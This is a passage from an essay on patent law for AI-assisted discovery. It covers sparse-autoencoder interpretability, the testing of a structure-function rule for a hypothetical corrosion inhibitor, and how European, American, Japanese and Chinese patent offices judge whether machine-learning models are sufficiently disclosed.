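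A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list in a longer form that is mostly zeros. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of spreading 480 numbers over 20,000. *PairSAE* (2026) sets out the common form of the calculation:

**h** = σ(E**x** + **b**), **x̂** = D**h** + **c**.

Here **x** is the original list and **h** the long one, whose entries researchers call features. E and D are tables of weights, **b** and **c** are constants, and σ sets negative values to zero. Many versions also keep only a fixed number of the largest entries in **h**. Training adjusts the weights to bring **x̂** as close as possible to **x**. Since only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to correspond to something that recurs in the data, such as a place where proteins bind zinc. Researchers then collect the proteins on which a feature is most active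 and work out what they share.

*InterPLM* (2024) applies the method to the protein model ESM-2. It reports up to 2,548 interpretable features in a single layer and matches features to 143 known biological concepts. If a feature for a known motif is active on a protein whose database entry omits that motif, the entry may be incomplete, which a biologist can check. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that ESM-2 represents proteins with a mixture of general features and features specific to one protein family.

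Family-specific features are of limited use in supporting a patent claim. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that folds proteins, reports a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 13.7 percent matched a known annotation. Only 1.1 percent matched in an untrained autoencoder, so the features carry information. But most of the matched features detect a protein family or domain, and a feature that is active on a family may show only that its members are related. An applicant who relied on such a feature to claim everything with a certain function would be in much the same position as AbbVie, whose 300 antibodies all descended from one parent.

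Labels are also much easier to write than to verify. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes another set of 16,384 features, from a different protein model. GPT-5 wrote a biological description for each one, assigning 2,984 to binding sites and 1,189 to catalytic function. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but some of the descriptions are probably wrong.

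### Rules from scientific models, and wrong explanations

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, is one of the clearest attempts to turn a model's internals into a stated rule. It concerns Pleiades, a model of human DNA and its chemical marks. Another company, Prima Mente, had built on Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. A sparse autoencoder showed that the detector relied mostly on nine features, all of which tracked the length of the fragments, although researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most.

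The researchers then discarded the large model. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidates, and selected 11 that were consistently useful in a group of 81 people. They combined the 11 in a simple formula and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It scored 0.78, meaning it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78 percent of the time; random guessing would score 0.5. Similar formulas based on chemical marks, or on the types of cell the DNA came from, scored 0.55 and 0.54.

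People can state this rule, and it was tested on new people, but the evidence for it is still weak. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps those of the other formulas. A version that added the other kinds of measure scored 0.84 on the Alzheimer's data but only 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. The signal might be specific to Alzheimer's, or it might reflect how one set of laboratories handled its samples. Goodfire warns that fragment length may be a proxy for another factor.

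*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a stronger experiment that supports a narrower conclusion. Its developers analysed a model's internal factors and identified a possible cancer treatment that combines the immune protein IL-18 with a drug that blocks the enzyme CD73. In liver tumour samples from patients, the combination killed more cancer cells than either treatment alone, and it also worked in mice. An applicant could use those results to claim the combination, but the results don't provide a rule for choosing others. The developers also checked factors from a model of orbits against an established scaling law. Recovering a known law is a good test of the method, but it doesn't produce a patentable discovery.

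Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often explanations are wrong for features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They screened 141 features by showing a language model four examples on which a feature was active and one on which it was not, and asking for the odd one out. Seventeen features passed. In a separate step, the same language model wrote a one-sentence description of each of these, and they compared the descriptions with annotations that biologists had made.

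Each description named the right amino acid. Many also included where in a protein the feature was active, for example at sites that hold a zinc atom. The researchers could test 16 of these statements about location, and they confirmed 11. The other five sounded just as plausible. Some of them may be true if the test was too weak to confirm them, but a patent attorney who copied all 16 into an application would probably have included several false ones.

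A trivial rule based only on which amino acids the examples had in common explained most of the screening results. It picked the odd one out with 36.3 percent accuracy, compared with 34.3 percent for the language model. So a feature could pass the screen without anyone having identified a biological pattern beyond the amino acid.

One of the best-supported features was active on a histidine in a three-letter motif found in many enzymes. In proteins with the motif, the feature was active on no other histidine, but it detected only nine of the 23 copies of the motif in the data. A description can be accurate about what a feature detects even if the feature misses most members of the class described.

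The features themselves are also in doubt. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well. On real networks, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A feature that makes sense to a reader is therefore weak evidence that training has found anything.

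Another problem, raised in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), is that anyone who searches thousands of features will find correlations by chance. With 16,384 independent features and a threshold that an unrelated feature passes 1 percent of the time, about 164 would seem related to rust even if none were. Testing the features that pass on new compounds removes most of these false matches.

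Even a real feature may not affect the prediction. Researchers can check by changing the feature inside the model and seeing whether the output changes. *Improving Variant Effect Prediction by Steering Sparse Mechanistic Features* reports that adjusting selected features improved a protein model's predictions across 114 sets of measured mutations, which suggests that some features do affect its output. These tests only provide evidence about the model, so researchers still have to make proteins, or try to protect steel, to learn whether a feature matters outside it.

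### Testing a rule for compound K

The firm's rule requires the sulfur atom and a chain of six to ten carbons. The chemist can easily explain the rule by saying that sulfur sticks to metal and a long chain keeps water away. She should be suspicious of how easily the explanation came, because she could have made up an equally good one for a short chain.

To test a rule properly, the chemist first writes it down, then makes some compounds that should work under the rule and some that should fail. Each compound in the second group should break only one of the rule's conditions, because a random molecule would probably fail anyway and so wouldn't show where the class ends. She picks the compounds in each group at random and widely varies the parts of the molecule that the rule doesn't mention, because a claim based on the rule would allow anything there.

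Suppose she makes 80 compounds and counts those that halve corrosion.

| Compounds made | The rule predicts | Made | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur, chain of 6 to 10 carbons | Success | 40 | 36 |
| Oxygen instead of sulfur, chain of 6 to 10 | Failure | 20 | 1 |
| Sulfur, chain of 4 or 5 | Failure | 10 | 9 |
| Sulfur, chain of 2 or 3 | Failure | 10 | 4 |

The rule made four errors among the 40 predicted successes and 14 among the 40 predicted failures. The sulfur condition was mostly right, since only one in 20 compounds without the sulfur worked. The chain condition was wrong. Compounds with chains of four or five carbons worked as often as those with chains of six to ten, so the predictor had probably seen few short chains in training.

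She should also compare the rule with a simpler one, as Jedryszek and Crook did. Of the 60 compounds with sulfur, 82 percent (49) worked. Also requiring a chain of at least four carbons raises the success rate to 90 percent (45 of 50). The chain condition therefore helps, but much less than the sulfur condition does.

The obvious correction is to allow chains of four to ten carbons. But she chose that range after seeing the results, so the same results can't confirm it. She makes 30 more compounds, chosen at random from the corrected class, and 28 work. If the true rate were 80 percent or lower, 28 or more would work less than 5 percent of the time.

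The firm could then claim, for example, a method of protecting steel from salt water by adding, at a stated dose, a compound with K's core, a sulfur atom on the ring carbon next to the nitrogen, and an unbranched chain of four to ten carbon atoms. The specification would give the rule, a general synthesis, and all 110 results, including the failures, which show where the class ends.

This claim is much better than one that relies on the predictor. A reader needs about 1.1 tests per success instead of 2.4, and a rival can tell whether the claim covers a molecule by looking at it. The predictor's low recall also matters less, because the claim excludes working compounds from other families and the firm doesn't have to teach anyone how to find them. However, rivals are free to sell those compounds.

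About 7 percent of the compounds in the class would still not work. Courts tolerate a few failures in a claim, and the firm could exclude them by requiring in the claim that the compound halve corrosion. Readers would then have to test each compound, but few of the compounds would fail.

A different risk is that chemists already know the rule. If they knew that sulfur beside a nitrogen protects steel, the firm has spent its money rediscovering it, and an examiner may call the whole class of compounds obvious. The firm should search the literature for the rule as well as for the compounds.

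### What a wrong theory costs

If the chemist puts her explanation about the long chain into the patent and later finds that it is false, the consequences depend heavily on where in the patent she put it. The Federal Circuit's *Raytheon Company v. Roper Corporation* (1983) illustrates this.

Sumner Torrey designed an oven for Roper that could cook with heat or microwaves and clean itself by heating its walls to about 900 °F. During cleaning, food residue sometimes caught fire. Makers feared that the sudden pressure from these fires would blow burnt particles into the waveguide, the metal tube that carries the microwaves. Torrey placed the waveguide under the oven and let air rise through it. To his surprise, it stayed clean. His patent explained that rising air kept flowing through the waveguide during the fires and stopped anything from entering it from the oven.

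The trial judge found this was wrong, because the air did not keep rising during a fire. But Roper had sold about 24,000 of the ovens without a complaint about contamination. Claim 1 required the air to keep flowing into the oven despite the pressure, and the Federal Circuit held it invalid because no oven could do that. Claims 2 to 7 described the arrangement without this requirement. The court reversed the ruling that those claims lacked utility, and wrote that "a patentee is not responsible for the correctness of such theories and explanations" when the validity of the claims doesn't depend on them.

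Raytheon argued that the theory was the essence of the invention, so it belonged in every claim. The judges refused to read it into claims that didn't mention it. Claim 1 would have been useless to Roper in any case, because it required something impossible, which Raytheon's oven couldn't do, so the oven didn't infringe.

A theory in the description can still narrow the patent if the firm words it carelessly, for instance by writing that "the present invention" works by forming a film. In *Verizon v. Vonage* (2007), the Federal Circuit relied on similar wording to limit what the claims covered. A rival whose compound protected steel in some other way might then not infringe. The firm must also believe what it writes, because deliberately deceiving the patent office can make the whole patent unenforceable.

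An odd theory can put a patent application at risk even if the product works. Seymore notes in *Patently Impossible* (2011) that applications that challenge well-established scientific principles raise concerns at the USPTO, which usually lead to a rejection for lack of usefulness. An applicant with good measurements and a strange explanation from a language model may do better to submit only the measurements.

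The protection in *Raytheon* doesn't extend to a theory that the patent relies on as evidence. If the firm had tested only K and claimed the whole class because long chains keep water away, the short-chain results would have removed its reason to expect the untested members to work. The same applies to a false structure-function correlation. If a challenger makes 20 compounds that fit the stated rule and 15 fail, the challenger has shown that readers can't tell from the patent which members work, and the firm can't defend the rule by calling it only a theory.

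## Disclosing the model itself

The firm with compound K could leave its predictor out of its patent, but the vendor that built the predictor has no molecule to claim. If the vendor claims the trained model or the method of training it, the patent must enable readers to build a model that performs as described.

Since 2020, patent offices have refused a series of machine-learning applications, mostly because the applicant left out information it could have disclosed, such as the training data. They rarely object that nobody can explain a model's choices.

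### The blood-pressure network

Doctors can use the pressure in the aorta, the body's main artery, to calculate how much blood the heart pumps, but measuring that pressure directly means threading a tube into the aorta. In *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020), decided by the EPO Boards of Appeal, the applicant proposed measuring the pressure in an outlying artery and using a neural network to convert the reading into the equivalent aortic pressure curve. Claim 1 required only that the network learn its weights, the adjustable values inside it.

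The board held that the application did not disclose the invention sufficiently. The application advised training on data from patients of varied age, sex, constitution and health, but it did not identify suitable input data or provide even one suitable dataset. In the board's view, a skilled person therefore could not repeat the training.

This seems harsh given what else the applicant had written. The American version, quoted in Mondaq's *A tale of two jurisdictions*, describes a three-layer network that learns from pairs of curves, one measured in the aorta and one in a peripheral artery. Maucher Jenkins' *The misunderstood classic* adds that the description suggested a standard type of network. An engineer with access to a hospital would seem to know what data to collect. According to Keltie, American examiners raised no comparable objection.

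The board's reasoning is short partly because nobody argued the other side. Hagel points out in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data* that the board raised the objection itself. The applicant didn't answer the objection and asked for a decision on the papers.

The board also found that the claim lacked an inventive step. The applicant argued that its network accounted for resonances in the arteries between the aorta and the point of measurement. The board was not convinced, because neither the claim nor the description gave details of the training, and every neural network gets its weights by learning. A 2001 conference paper had already used a network for the same conversion. An applicant who discloses too little about training can therefore fail on inventive step as well as disclosure, because it has no evidence that its network improves on older methods.

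Under European law, a known technique can be obvious and yet beyond the skilled person's ability to carry out. This is because examiners can cite a single obscure paper against an applicant's inventive step, but an applicant filling a gap in its disclosure usually has to rely on common general knowledge.

### What later applicants left out

Two months before the blood-pressure decision, another board refused an application for a system that detects whether drivers are alert. According to Bardehle Pagenberg's *Machine learning based driver alertness detection insufficiently disclosed*, the application did not give the mathematical methods.

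In *T 1191/19 (Neuronal plasticity/INSTITUTGUTTMANN)* (EPO Board of Appeal, 2022), the applicant wanted to predict which mental exercises would help a particular patient, for instance in rehabilitation. Two classifiers would learn from earlier patients' records, and a third model would combine their predictions. The application did not give any example of training or validation data, the minimum number of patients, the relevant patient characteristics, the rules for training the classifiers or the structure of the networks. The board called the disclosure "an invitation to a research programme".

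The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0606/21* (2023) concerned a network for checking how well a self-driving car had predicted another vehicle's path. According to Maucher Jenkins, the developers trained it on predicted and actual paths, with a score for how similar they were. In use, the network received only the predicted path, but the applicant still claimed its output as a "similarity score". *Shedding light on the black box* (Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl, 2026) explains that this left open what the score compared the path with. A network might learn to tell a realistic path from an unrealistic one without seeing the actual path, but the applicant would have had to explain how.

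Ortlieb and colleagues also describe T 1539/20, which concerned monitoring the performance of large computer systems. Readers had to map a decentralised system onto a hierarchical model, but the applicant gave no rule for this. The board thought automating a process engineer's mental work would usually be too much for the average skilled person. *The sufficiency of disclosure of AI inventions* (2024) places T 1526/20 in the same line of decisions.

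Another of their examples, a Google application on training a small model to imitate a larger one, is weaker authority on disclosure. According to the EPO Boards of Appeal, the examiners refused Google's main request for lack of inventive step, and the board's provisional view rested on the same ground.

The fullest argument about opacity came in the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1669/21* (2024). Steelmakers line the vessels that hold molten metal with heat-resistant brick, which gradually wears away. The patentee claimed a method of collecting data about the vessel and its use, building a "computational model" from the data and calculating the wear. The claim named broad categories of data, such as "metallurgical parameters", but the patent gave no example of which measurements to choose and did not specify the type of neural network or how to train it.

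The patentee replied that machine learning removes the need to know how each quantity affects the wear, because the model works that out in training and learns to ignore irrelevant inputs. The board accepted, for the sake of argument, that training filters out irrelevant inputs, but said that training cannot make up for a missing input that is important. Without a worked example, nobody could tell whether the claimed categories included the inputs that matter most.

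The patentee also said that a steel mill could train the model on its everyday records. But steelmakers try to keep conditions constant, so those records contain little variation, and a model might learn accidental correlations from them. The board concluded that the patent offered only the general idea of connecting inputs to outputs through a "black box" and the assumption that this would work.

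The board wanted specific inputs, a specific output, a particular model, a training procedure and some evidence that the result was any good. The owner of an opaque model can supply all of these. Although the board's reasoning sounds like an objection to opacity, its list of what was missing does not include an explanation of how the model reaches its answers.

### One good example and a broad claim

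In November 2025 an EPO Board of Appeal revoked a patent held by Ebara, a Japanese maker of waste plants, on estimating the composition of rubbish from photographs of a waste pit (*T 0048/24*, 2025). The claim covered any kind of machine learning. The input could be anything from a raw photograph to an average colour, and the output could be a rough label (high, medium or low heat value) or a flammability index in steps of 1 percent.

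Ebara argued that everyone knew plant operators sorted waste by eye into three classes, and that a standard image-recognition network could imitate them. A month before the hearing, it filed an annex to prove this, with sample photographs, statistics on the training data, the algorithm and learning process, the measured accuracy, and results on new photographs.

The board agreed that the annex showed one successful way of carrying out the invention. But its information was not in the patent, and skilled people did not already know all of it. Even if the patent had included it, readers would not have learned how to get from three rough labels to a precision of 1 percent, or how to estimate other properties. They would have had to try combinations of data and models with no advice on where to start.

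Ebara's annex is a good template for what to file at the outset, together with a claim little broader than the example. The board refused to treat the gaps it had listed as a general test. It saw no reason to treat machine learning differently from other inventions, and thought that clearly defined inputs and outputs might sometimes let a skilled person work out the rest. It also declined to derive general criteria from the blood-pressure case, because that decision lacks a detailed explanation of what was missing.

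### What the European guidelines ask for

The 2025 edition of *Mathematical methods*, part of the EPO's guidelines for examiners, says that if a technical effect depends on particular characteristics of the training data, the applicant must disclose those characteristics unless a skilled person could determine them without undue burden. Applicants generally don't have to provide the dataset itself. They can support the effect with explanations, mathematical proof or experimental data, but "mere assertions are not enough".

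The EPO and its member states had agreed on much the same position in *Common practice as regards the examination of computer-implemented inventions and artificial intelligence* (2023), which national offices apply voluntarily. The document also lets offices assume, when judging obviousness, that skilled people know the common AI tools. An applicant who relies on the reader's knowledge of standard networks to fill gaps in a disclosure should therefore expect the examiner to use that knowledge when assessing obviousness.

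The current edition of the EPO's Guidelines for Examination was due to take effect on 1 April 2026, according to Mathys & Squire's *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination* (2026). Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO guidelines* describes an added example that requires the application to make it credible that the claimed model achieves the purpose or effect stated in the claim. European attorneys have mostly taken the changes calmly. EIP's *Why US companies should encourage close collaboration* calls similar additions in earlier guidelines a fairly straightforward use of existing principles.

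For the blood-pressure network, the relevant characteristics would probably include the number of patients, where on the body staff took the readings, how often the sensor sampled the pressure and how the two curves were matched in time. These would fit on a page. Hagel defends this approach by comparing it with software patents. Applicants once printed source code, but later they only had to describe the program well enough for a programmer to write it. Similarly, describing how to select and process the data would teach the reader to prepare a new dataset.

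### Three American appeals

In the United States, applicants can appeal an examiner's refusal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board. *Disclosing the undisclosable* (Rao and Hopfinger, 2026) compares three of the Board's decisions on machine learning.

In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), the claims included a model trained to decide whether a person was in a particular group of users. The examiner objected that the applicant had not supplied the learning algorithm. The board reversed because the specification described the training inputs, the desired outputs and how to use the model. A skilled person could choose a neural network or a simple linear regression and train it by well-known methods.

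In *Ex parte Allen* (2021), the board reached the opposite result. The claimed system read patients' records and scored their medications to decide which to remove from a list. The specification did not explain how to produce or compare the scores, and stated that an expert might set their weights or a machine might learn them. Because the scoring was the inventive part, the board required the applicant to explain it.

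Rao and Hopfinger conclude from these two cases that applicants can describe conventional techniques briefly but must explain whatever is new. *Ex parte Lev* (2024), an enablement case, suggests that a brief description of a conventional technique is not always enough. The applicants claimed a way of detecting anomalies with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to spot it. They argued that readers could treat the networks as a black box, since only the handling of the data was new. The board accepted that the field was mature, with more than 10,000 publications discussing such networks. It still upheld the refusal, because the applicants had described the task as "extremely complex" and given no working example. The examiner had listed 18 missing items, including loss functions (the measure of error that training reduces), the layout of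 the networks and an analysis of whether training would settle on a stable result.

*Kirti* and *Lev* concern different duties but are still hard to reconcile completely. Neither binds later panels, so the vendor would be wise to prepare for a panel like the one in *Lev*. Courts have traditionally treated software as a predictable art, but that may change for AI. Sterne Kessler's *Taking a Cue from the "Unpredictable Arts"* reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged the USPTO to treat AI as unpredictable because small changes in data or design can greatly change the output. The USPTO took no position and referred examiners to the *Wands* factors.

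### Japan and China

In the Japan Patent Office's Case 46, a hypothetical applicant claims a system that estimates the sugar content of vegetables from a photograph of the person who grew them. The system uses a neural network trained on pictures of growers' faces and the sweetness of their crops. The applicant mentions features such as head length and nose width.

The office refuses the claim for lack of enablement. The applicant describes no correlation between faces and sugar, skilled people know of none, and no results show that the trained model predicts anything. As with the untested glue in Case 51, a reader could follow the instructions but would have no reason to think the result would work.

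An applicant can overcome the objection without explaining why faces and vegetables should be related. For the system in Case 49 that estimates weight from a face, a statistical correlation for one angle of the jaw was enough. In Case 50, a model predicts how often a substance causes allergies in people from changes in the shape of human cells exposed to it. The broad claim, covering any measurements of cell shape and any allergic reaction, fails. A narrower claim passes because the applicant tested the model with three measures of shape for one reaction, contact dermatitis (a skin rash). The office does not require an explanation of why those three measures predict a rash.

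China reached a similar position through its appeals. Sterne Kessler reports that the Chinese patent office, in commenting on a refused AI application, required applicants to define what their data mean, specify the model and describe how they trained and optimised it. Under the office's revised examination guidelines, in force since 1 January 2026, an applicant whose invention lies in building or training a model must describe the model's necessary modules, layers or connections, and the training steps and parameters. An applicant who applies a model to a particular field must show how its inputs and outputs relate.

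One of the guidelines' examples of failure closely resembles the vegetable case. The applicant predicts cancer from blood tests and features of the patient's face without establishing which of these are related to cancer.

### What an applicant can hand over

The vendor can disclose its predictor in several parts, and each lets the reader do something different. The hyperparameters in the table are settings that people choose before training, such as how long to train.

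| What the vendor discloses | What the reader can do | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the layers and their connections | Build an untrained network of the same shape | Everything the model learned |
| Training data, or instructions for collecting them | Train a model on the same kind of evidence | The vendor's choices during training |
| Hyperparameters | Repeat the training procedure | The data, and the chance events of the original run |
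| Code | Repeat the details nobody thought to write down, such as how the vendor cleaned the data | The data, and perhaps a computer that still runs the code |
| Weights | Run the vendor's own model and get its scores | A way to retrain it or check how the vendor made it |

To use a model's weights, the reader also needs its architecture and the exact method for converting a molecule into numbers, since a program that listed the atoms' properties in a different order would produce nonsense.

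Which parts the vendor needs to disclose depends on the claim. If it claims a particular trained predictor, the weights let readers use that predictor at once. If it claims a method of training predictors, the weights don't show readers how to train another, so the vendor has to teach the procedure and the choice of data. Ebara claimed a device that both trained a model and used it, so weights alone would not have been enough.

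The vendor can publish a small model in the application itself. A predictor with a million weights takes up about 4 megabytes at four bytes per weight. Printed at 500 weights a page, it would fill 2,000 pages, but American applicants already submit long program listings as text files. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, too many for any filing system built for documents.

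### The gap that chance leaves

Rao and Hopfinger point out that running the same code on the same data twice can produce models that perform differently. Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order. The vendor can record the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. This often makes a run repeatable on the same machine, but other chips may add numbers in a different order, causing tiny rounding differences that can grow over millions of steps.

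Under European law, a reader need not be able to repeat a described example exactly if the claimed process reliably leads to the desired product (T 281/86, cited in the EPO digest of case law). The vendor therefore has to show how reliable its training is.

Suppose the vendor trains its predictor 20 times from different starting points and checks the top 200 picks of each run against known measurements. Precision averages 20 percent and ranges from 12 to 27. If the vendor claims a method that achieves at least 20 percent, about half of the readers who follow its instructions will miss the target. If it claims at least 10 percent, all 20 runs meet the claim. The worst choice would be to report only the run that reached 27 percent, because no reader should expect to match it.

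Chance differences between training runs matter more if the model's scores define the claim. The firm with compound K had the option of claiming every relative that halves corrosion and is among the 33,600 its predictor flags. If a reader retrained the predictor and the new version flagged the same number but agreed on only 80 percent of them, about 6,700 compounds would be replaced by others. Two honest readers would then disagree about what the patent covers. That claim therefore needs the exact weights, and the firm has to keep them available for the life of the patent.

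### Depositing a model

Patent applicants had a similar problem with microbes. In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), the applicants had discovered antibiotics produced by a new strain, and words alone would not let a reader obtain that strain. Before filing, they deposited a sample in a US Department of Agriculture culture collection, which would release it to the public once the patent issued. The court accepted the deposit as part of an enabling disclosure.

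Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, an applicant can deposit a sample with one recognised collection, and every member country accepts the deposit. The collection checks that the organism is alive and stores it for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample. If the sample dies, the depositor must replace it. American rules require the depositor to lift restrictions on public access when the patent issues. In Europe, an applicant may allow only an independent expert access until the patent is granted, and recipients generally must promise to use the material only for experiments.

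Similarly, the owner of a trained model can copy it perfectly but may be unable to describe it well enough for someone else to recreate it. Haug Partners suggested that applicants deposit parts of their AI systems for download. The World Intellectual Property Organization asked in a 2020 issues paper whether a deposit system for algorithms would be useful, and the British government said in 2021 that it would study the feasibility, costs and benefits of one for training data. No major patent office appears to have set up such a system. American applicants cannot rely on a link to a file-sharing site, because anything essential to the disclosure has to be in the application or in another American patent document. The exception for deposits covers only biological material.

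A deposit would help most with a claim to one particular model and would do little for a broad claim. Wands had deposited one of his antibody-producing cell lines, so readers could get that antibody, but he still had to show that they could make the other antibodies his claims covered without undue experimentation. If Ebara had deposited a network that sorted waste into three classes, readers would still not have known how to build one accurate to 1 percent.

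Storing a 4-megabyte predictor would cost little, but keeping it usable would cost more. A frozen microbe needs only suitable conditions to grow again, whereas a model file from 2026 may need software that nobody maintains in 2046. Just as biologists check that stored samples are still alive, the depository could periodically run each model on a thousand reference inputs and compare the scores with those on file. The depositor would have to repair any model that failed.

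Loss of secrecy is a more serious objection. Anyone who receives the weights can copy them for nothing, use them in countries where the vendor has no patent and search for products the patent doesn't mention. Biotechnology companies have accepted some of this risk when depositing microbes, which also multiply, but a predictor trained on a million measurements may be the vendor's main asset. Restricting access to an independent expert would reduce the danger before grant, but if others could get the model afterwards, many vendors would probably prefer to keep it secret and give up the patent. The vendor may also have obtained its training data under a licence that forbids publishing it.

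The blood-pressure applicant could have met the board's demand for a suitable dataset by depositing its patients' recordings, but publishing medical records usually requires the patients' consent or some other legal basis. A later withdrawal of consent would be hard to reconcile with a deposit that has to last 30 years. Removing the names may not be enough if a patient's age, illness and hospital identify them. Depositing the weights is safer, but models sometimes memorise individual training records. For that invention, it was probably better to publish the characteristics of the data and the network's average error on patients outside its training data.

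## Whether disclosure law pushes inventors toward understanding

The firm can publish K's structure and test results, and the vendor can publish the predictor's weights, without anyone finding out why K protects steel. The law allows this. It could still reward inventors who find out more, but inventors have strong reasons to file early and explain little.

### Seymore's proposal

Seymore sorts inventions by whether a skilled person who sees one can tell how it works. A paper clip is transparent. The bent wire grips the paper because it springs back, and physics textbooks give the equation for the force, so an explanation in the patent would add nothing. Bag Balm, the udder ointment that Joyce Cortright rubbed on scalps, is opaque. Her patent identifies the active ingredient and gives a dose, but a chemist could know every ingredient and still not know why the ointment makes hair grow. Compound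 K is opaque in this sense too.

Under his proposal, an inventor who teaches others to make and use the invention would still get a patent. One who also explains how it works would find it easier to get broad claims. Seymore returns to his imaginary inventor who cures stomach ulcers with penicillin, and has this inventor write three claims to treating ulcers:

- Claim 1 covers treatment with any beta-lactam antibiotic, a class of thousands of compounds that share a certain ring.
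- Claim 2 covers treatment with any penam, a smaller family of beta-lactams with a common two-ring core.
- Claim 3 covers treatment with penicillin.

If the patent contains only the penicillin results, Seymore expects claim 3 to survive and the others to fail, because readers have no reason to believe the other drugs would work. He then supposes that the inventor identifies the bacterium responsible, *Helicobacter pylori*, and shows that penicillin kills it by interfering with how it builds its cell wall. If the patent includes these findings, he thinks the inventor might get all of claim 2 and some of claim 1.

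The inventor should get only part of claim 1. Microbiologists growing *H. pylori* use the antibiotic cefsulodin to kill other bacteria, because *H. pylori* survives it. Cefsulodin is a beta-lactam, so claim 1 covers it. Knowing how beta-lactams kill bacteria doesn't tell a reader which ones kill *H. pylori*.

His second illustration is a paper clip that works from either end. A drawing and a short description are enough to support a claim to such clips in every size and material, because readers already understand springiness and can work out which materials would be suitable. Courts would attribute this to mechanics being predictable, which it is largely because everyone knows the mechanism.

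Seymore would also put pressure on inventors who don't explain how their inventions work. Other people could make and use such an invention without a licence in order to investigate its mechanism, as long as they were going to publish what they learned. Inventors who explained the mechanism would keep the right to stop these experiments. American law now gives researchers almost no freedom to experiment like this. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit limited the exception for experiments to amusement, idle curiosity and "strictly philosophical inquiry", and excluded research that furthers an institution's business, which for a university includes most research. Seymore notes the legal scholar Alan Devlin's objection that freedom to experiment strips patentees of their right to exclude.

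Seymore admits several complications. Some mechanisms are hard to study. Doctors first used the painkiller acetaminophen in 1894, and researchers were still guessing how it worked 120 years later. A company that investigates its own drug may discover that it is unsafe. Judges may read a claim more narrowly because of how the patent describes the mechanism. Inventors will sometimes be wrong about the mechanism, and he would let them correct honest mistakes but make a patent unenforceable if they deliberately deceived the patent office. Examiners, who have between eight and 25 hours for each application, would have more to check.

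The largest complication is delay, so he makes the explanation optional. Doctors first reported treating ulcers with penicillin in 1951, but scientists did not agree that *H. pylori* causes ulcers until 1994. An inventor who had to wait for that explanation would have waited 43 years.

### What the firm would gain by explaining K

Since Seymore wrote, *Amgen* has made it harder to claim a class from a few examples, which gives firms more reason to find out what the members have in common. But applicants can already cite a mechanism to support a broad claim, so his proposal would mainly change the law on freedom to experiment.

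The firm's chemist suspects that K either forms a film on the steel or uses up the oxygen in the water. She could probably find out in a week or two. She would dip steel in a solution of K, rinse it and put it in clean salt water. If the steel stayed protected, K had left a film. If it rusted, she would measure the oxygen in salt water with and without K.

Neither answer would help the firm much. If K forms a film, readers learn to look for molecules that cling to steel, but many of those protect poorly, so the explanation wouldn't identify the 20,000 working relatives among K's million. The rule she found by testing, about the sulfur atom and the chain, identifies them much better and didn't require knowing the mechanism. If K uses up oxygen, the answer could even hurt the firm. Engineers have long added oxygen-removing chemicals to boiler water, so if chemists could have seen from K's structure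 that it would react with oxygen, an examiner might call its use obvious.

American law therefore gives the chemist a good reason to look for a rule and test it if she wants to claim a class. It gives her little reason to ask why the rule holds, and none if she claims only K.

Seymore's proposal also depends on explanations being hard to produce, so that having one shows the inventor did the work. Chatbots have made them easy to produce. An applicant isn't deceiving anyone by submitting a chatbot's explanation they sincerely believe, and an examiner with 25 hours can't run experiments to check it. The reward would work better if it went only to applicants who had tested a prediction of their explanation. If the chemist thinks K forms a film by attaching through its sulfur atom, she could predict that blocking that atom would stop K from working, then make the blocked compound and report whether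 it works.

### Filing first and explaining later

Since the America Invents Act of 2011, the United States has given a patent to the first inventor to file, as other countries do. Suppose the chemist wants eight months to study K's mechanism before filing, and rivals have licensed the same predictor. If there is a 5 percent chance each month that one of them files on K, she has about a one-in-three chance of losing the patent.

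Models make this worse by shortening the steps before filing. IPWatchdog's *When the Quantum-AI Invention Stack Speeds Up Discovery* (2026) argues that teams could once finish the technical work before deciding when to file, but that they have to decide during the work when each step takes only weeks. A preprint, a slide deck for investors or even a classroom demonstration can disclose the invention before the team files.

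Commentators disagree about whether companies that use AI file for patents too soon. According to Duke Law (2025), Janet Freilich and Arti Rai studied patents from 116 drug developers that rely on AI and concluded that these companies were patenting prematurely. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) replies that the study misunderstands how drug patents work, since the usual test is whether a skilled person could carry out the invention.

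The chemist can avoid choosing between speed and understanding by filing on K at once and on the class later. But her first application can be used against the second once it is published, usually 18 months after the earliest filing date. In Europe this applies immediately on publication. American law gives inventors a year's grace for their own publications, so she has about 30 months from her first filing to file on the class in the United States. American examiners may still insist that overlapping patents expire together.

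Suppose she puts the sulfur rule in the first application. Four years later, the firm finds that one compound covered by the rule also survives boiling water, and applies for a patent on it. An examiner could object that the rule gave chemists good reason to make this compound and expect it to work, since 28 of the 30 compounds in the firm's last test did. The firm would then have to show that the heat resistance was unexpected. If it had published only K, the examiner would have a weaker case, because only about 2 percent of K's relatives work and nobody could have known which.

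A company that plans a series of patents can therefore profit from keeping its field unpredictable. Seymore similarly argues that inventors who intend to patent improvements have a reason to disclose as little as possible in the first patent. The early patents then support narrower claims, but that may be worth accepting for a product that rivals can't easily imitate.
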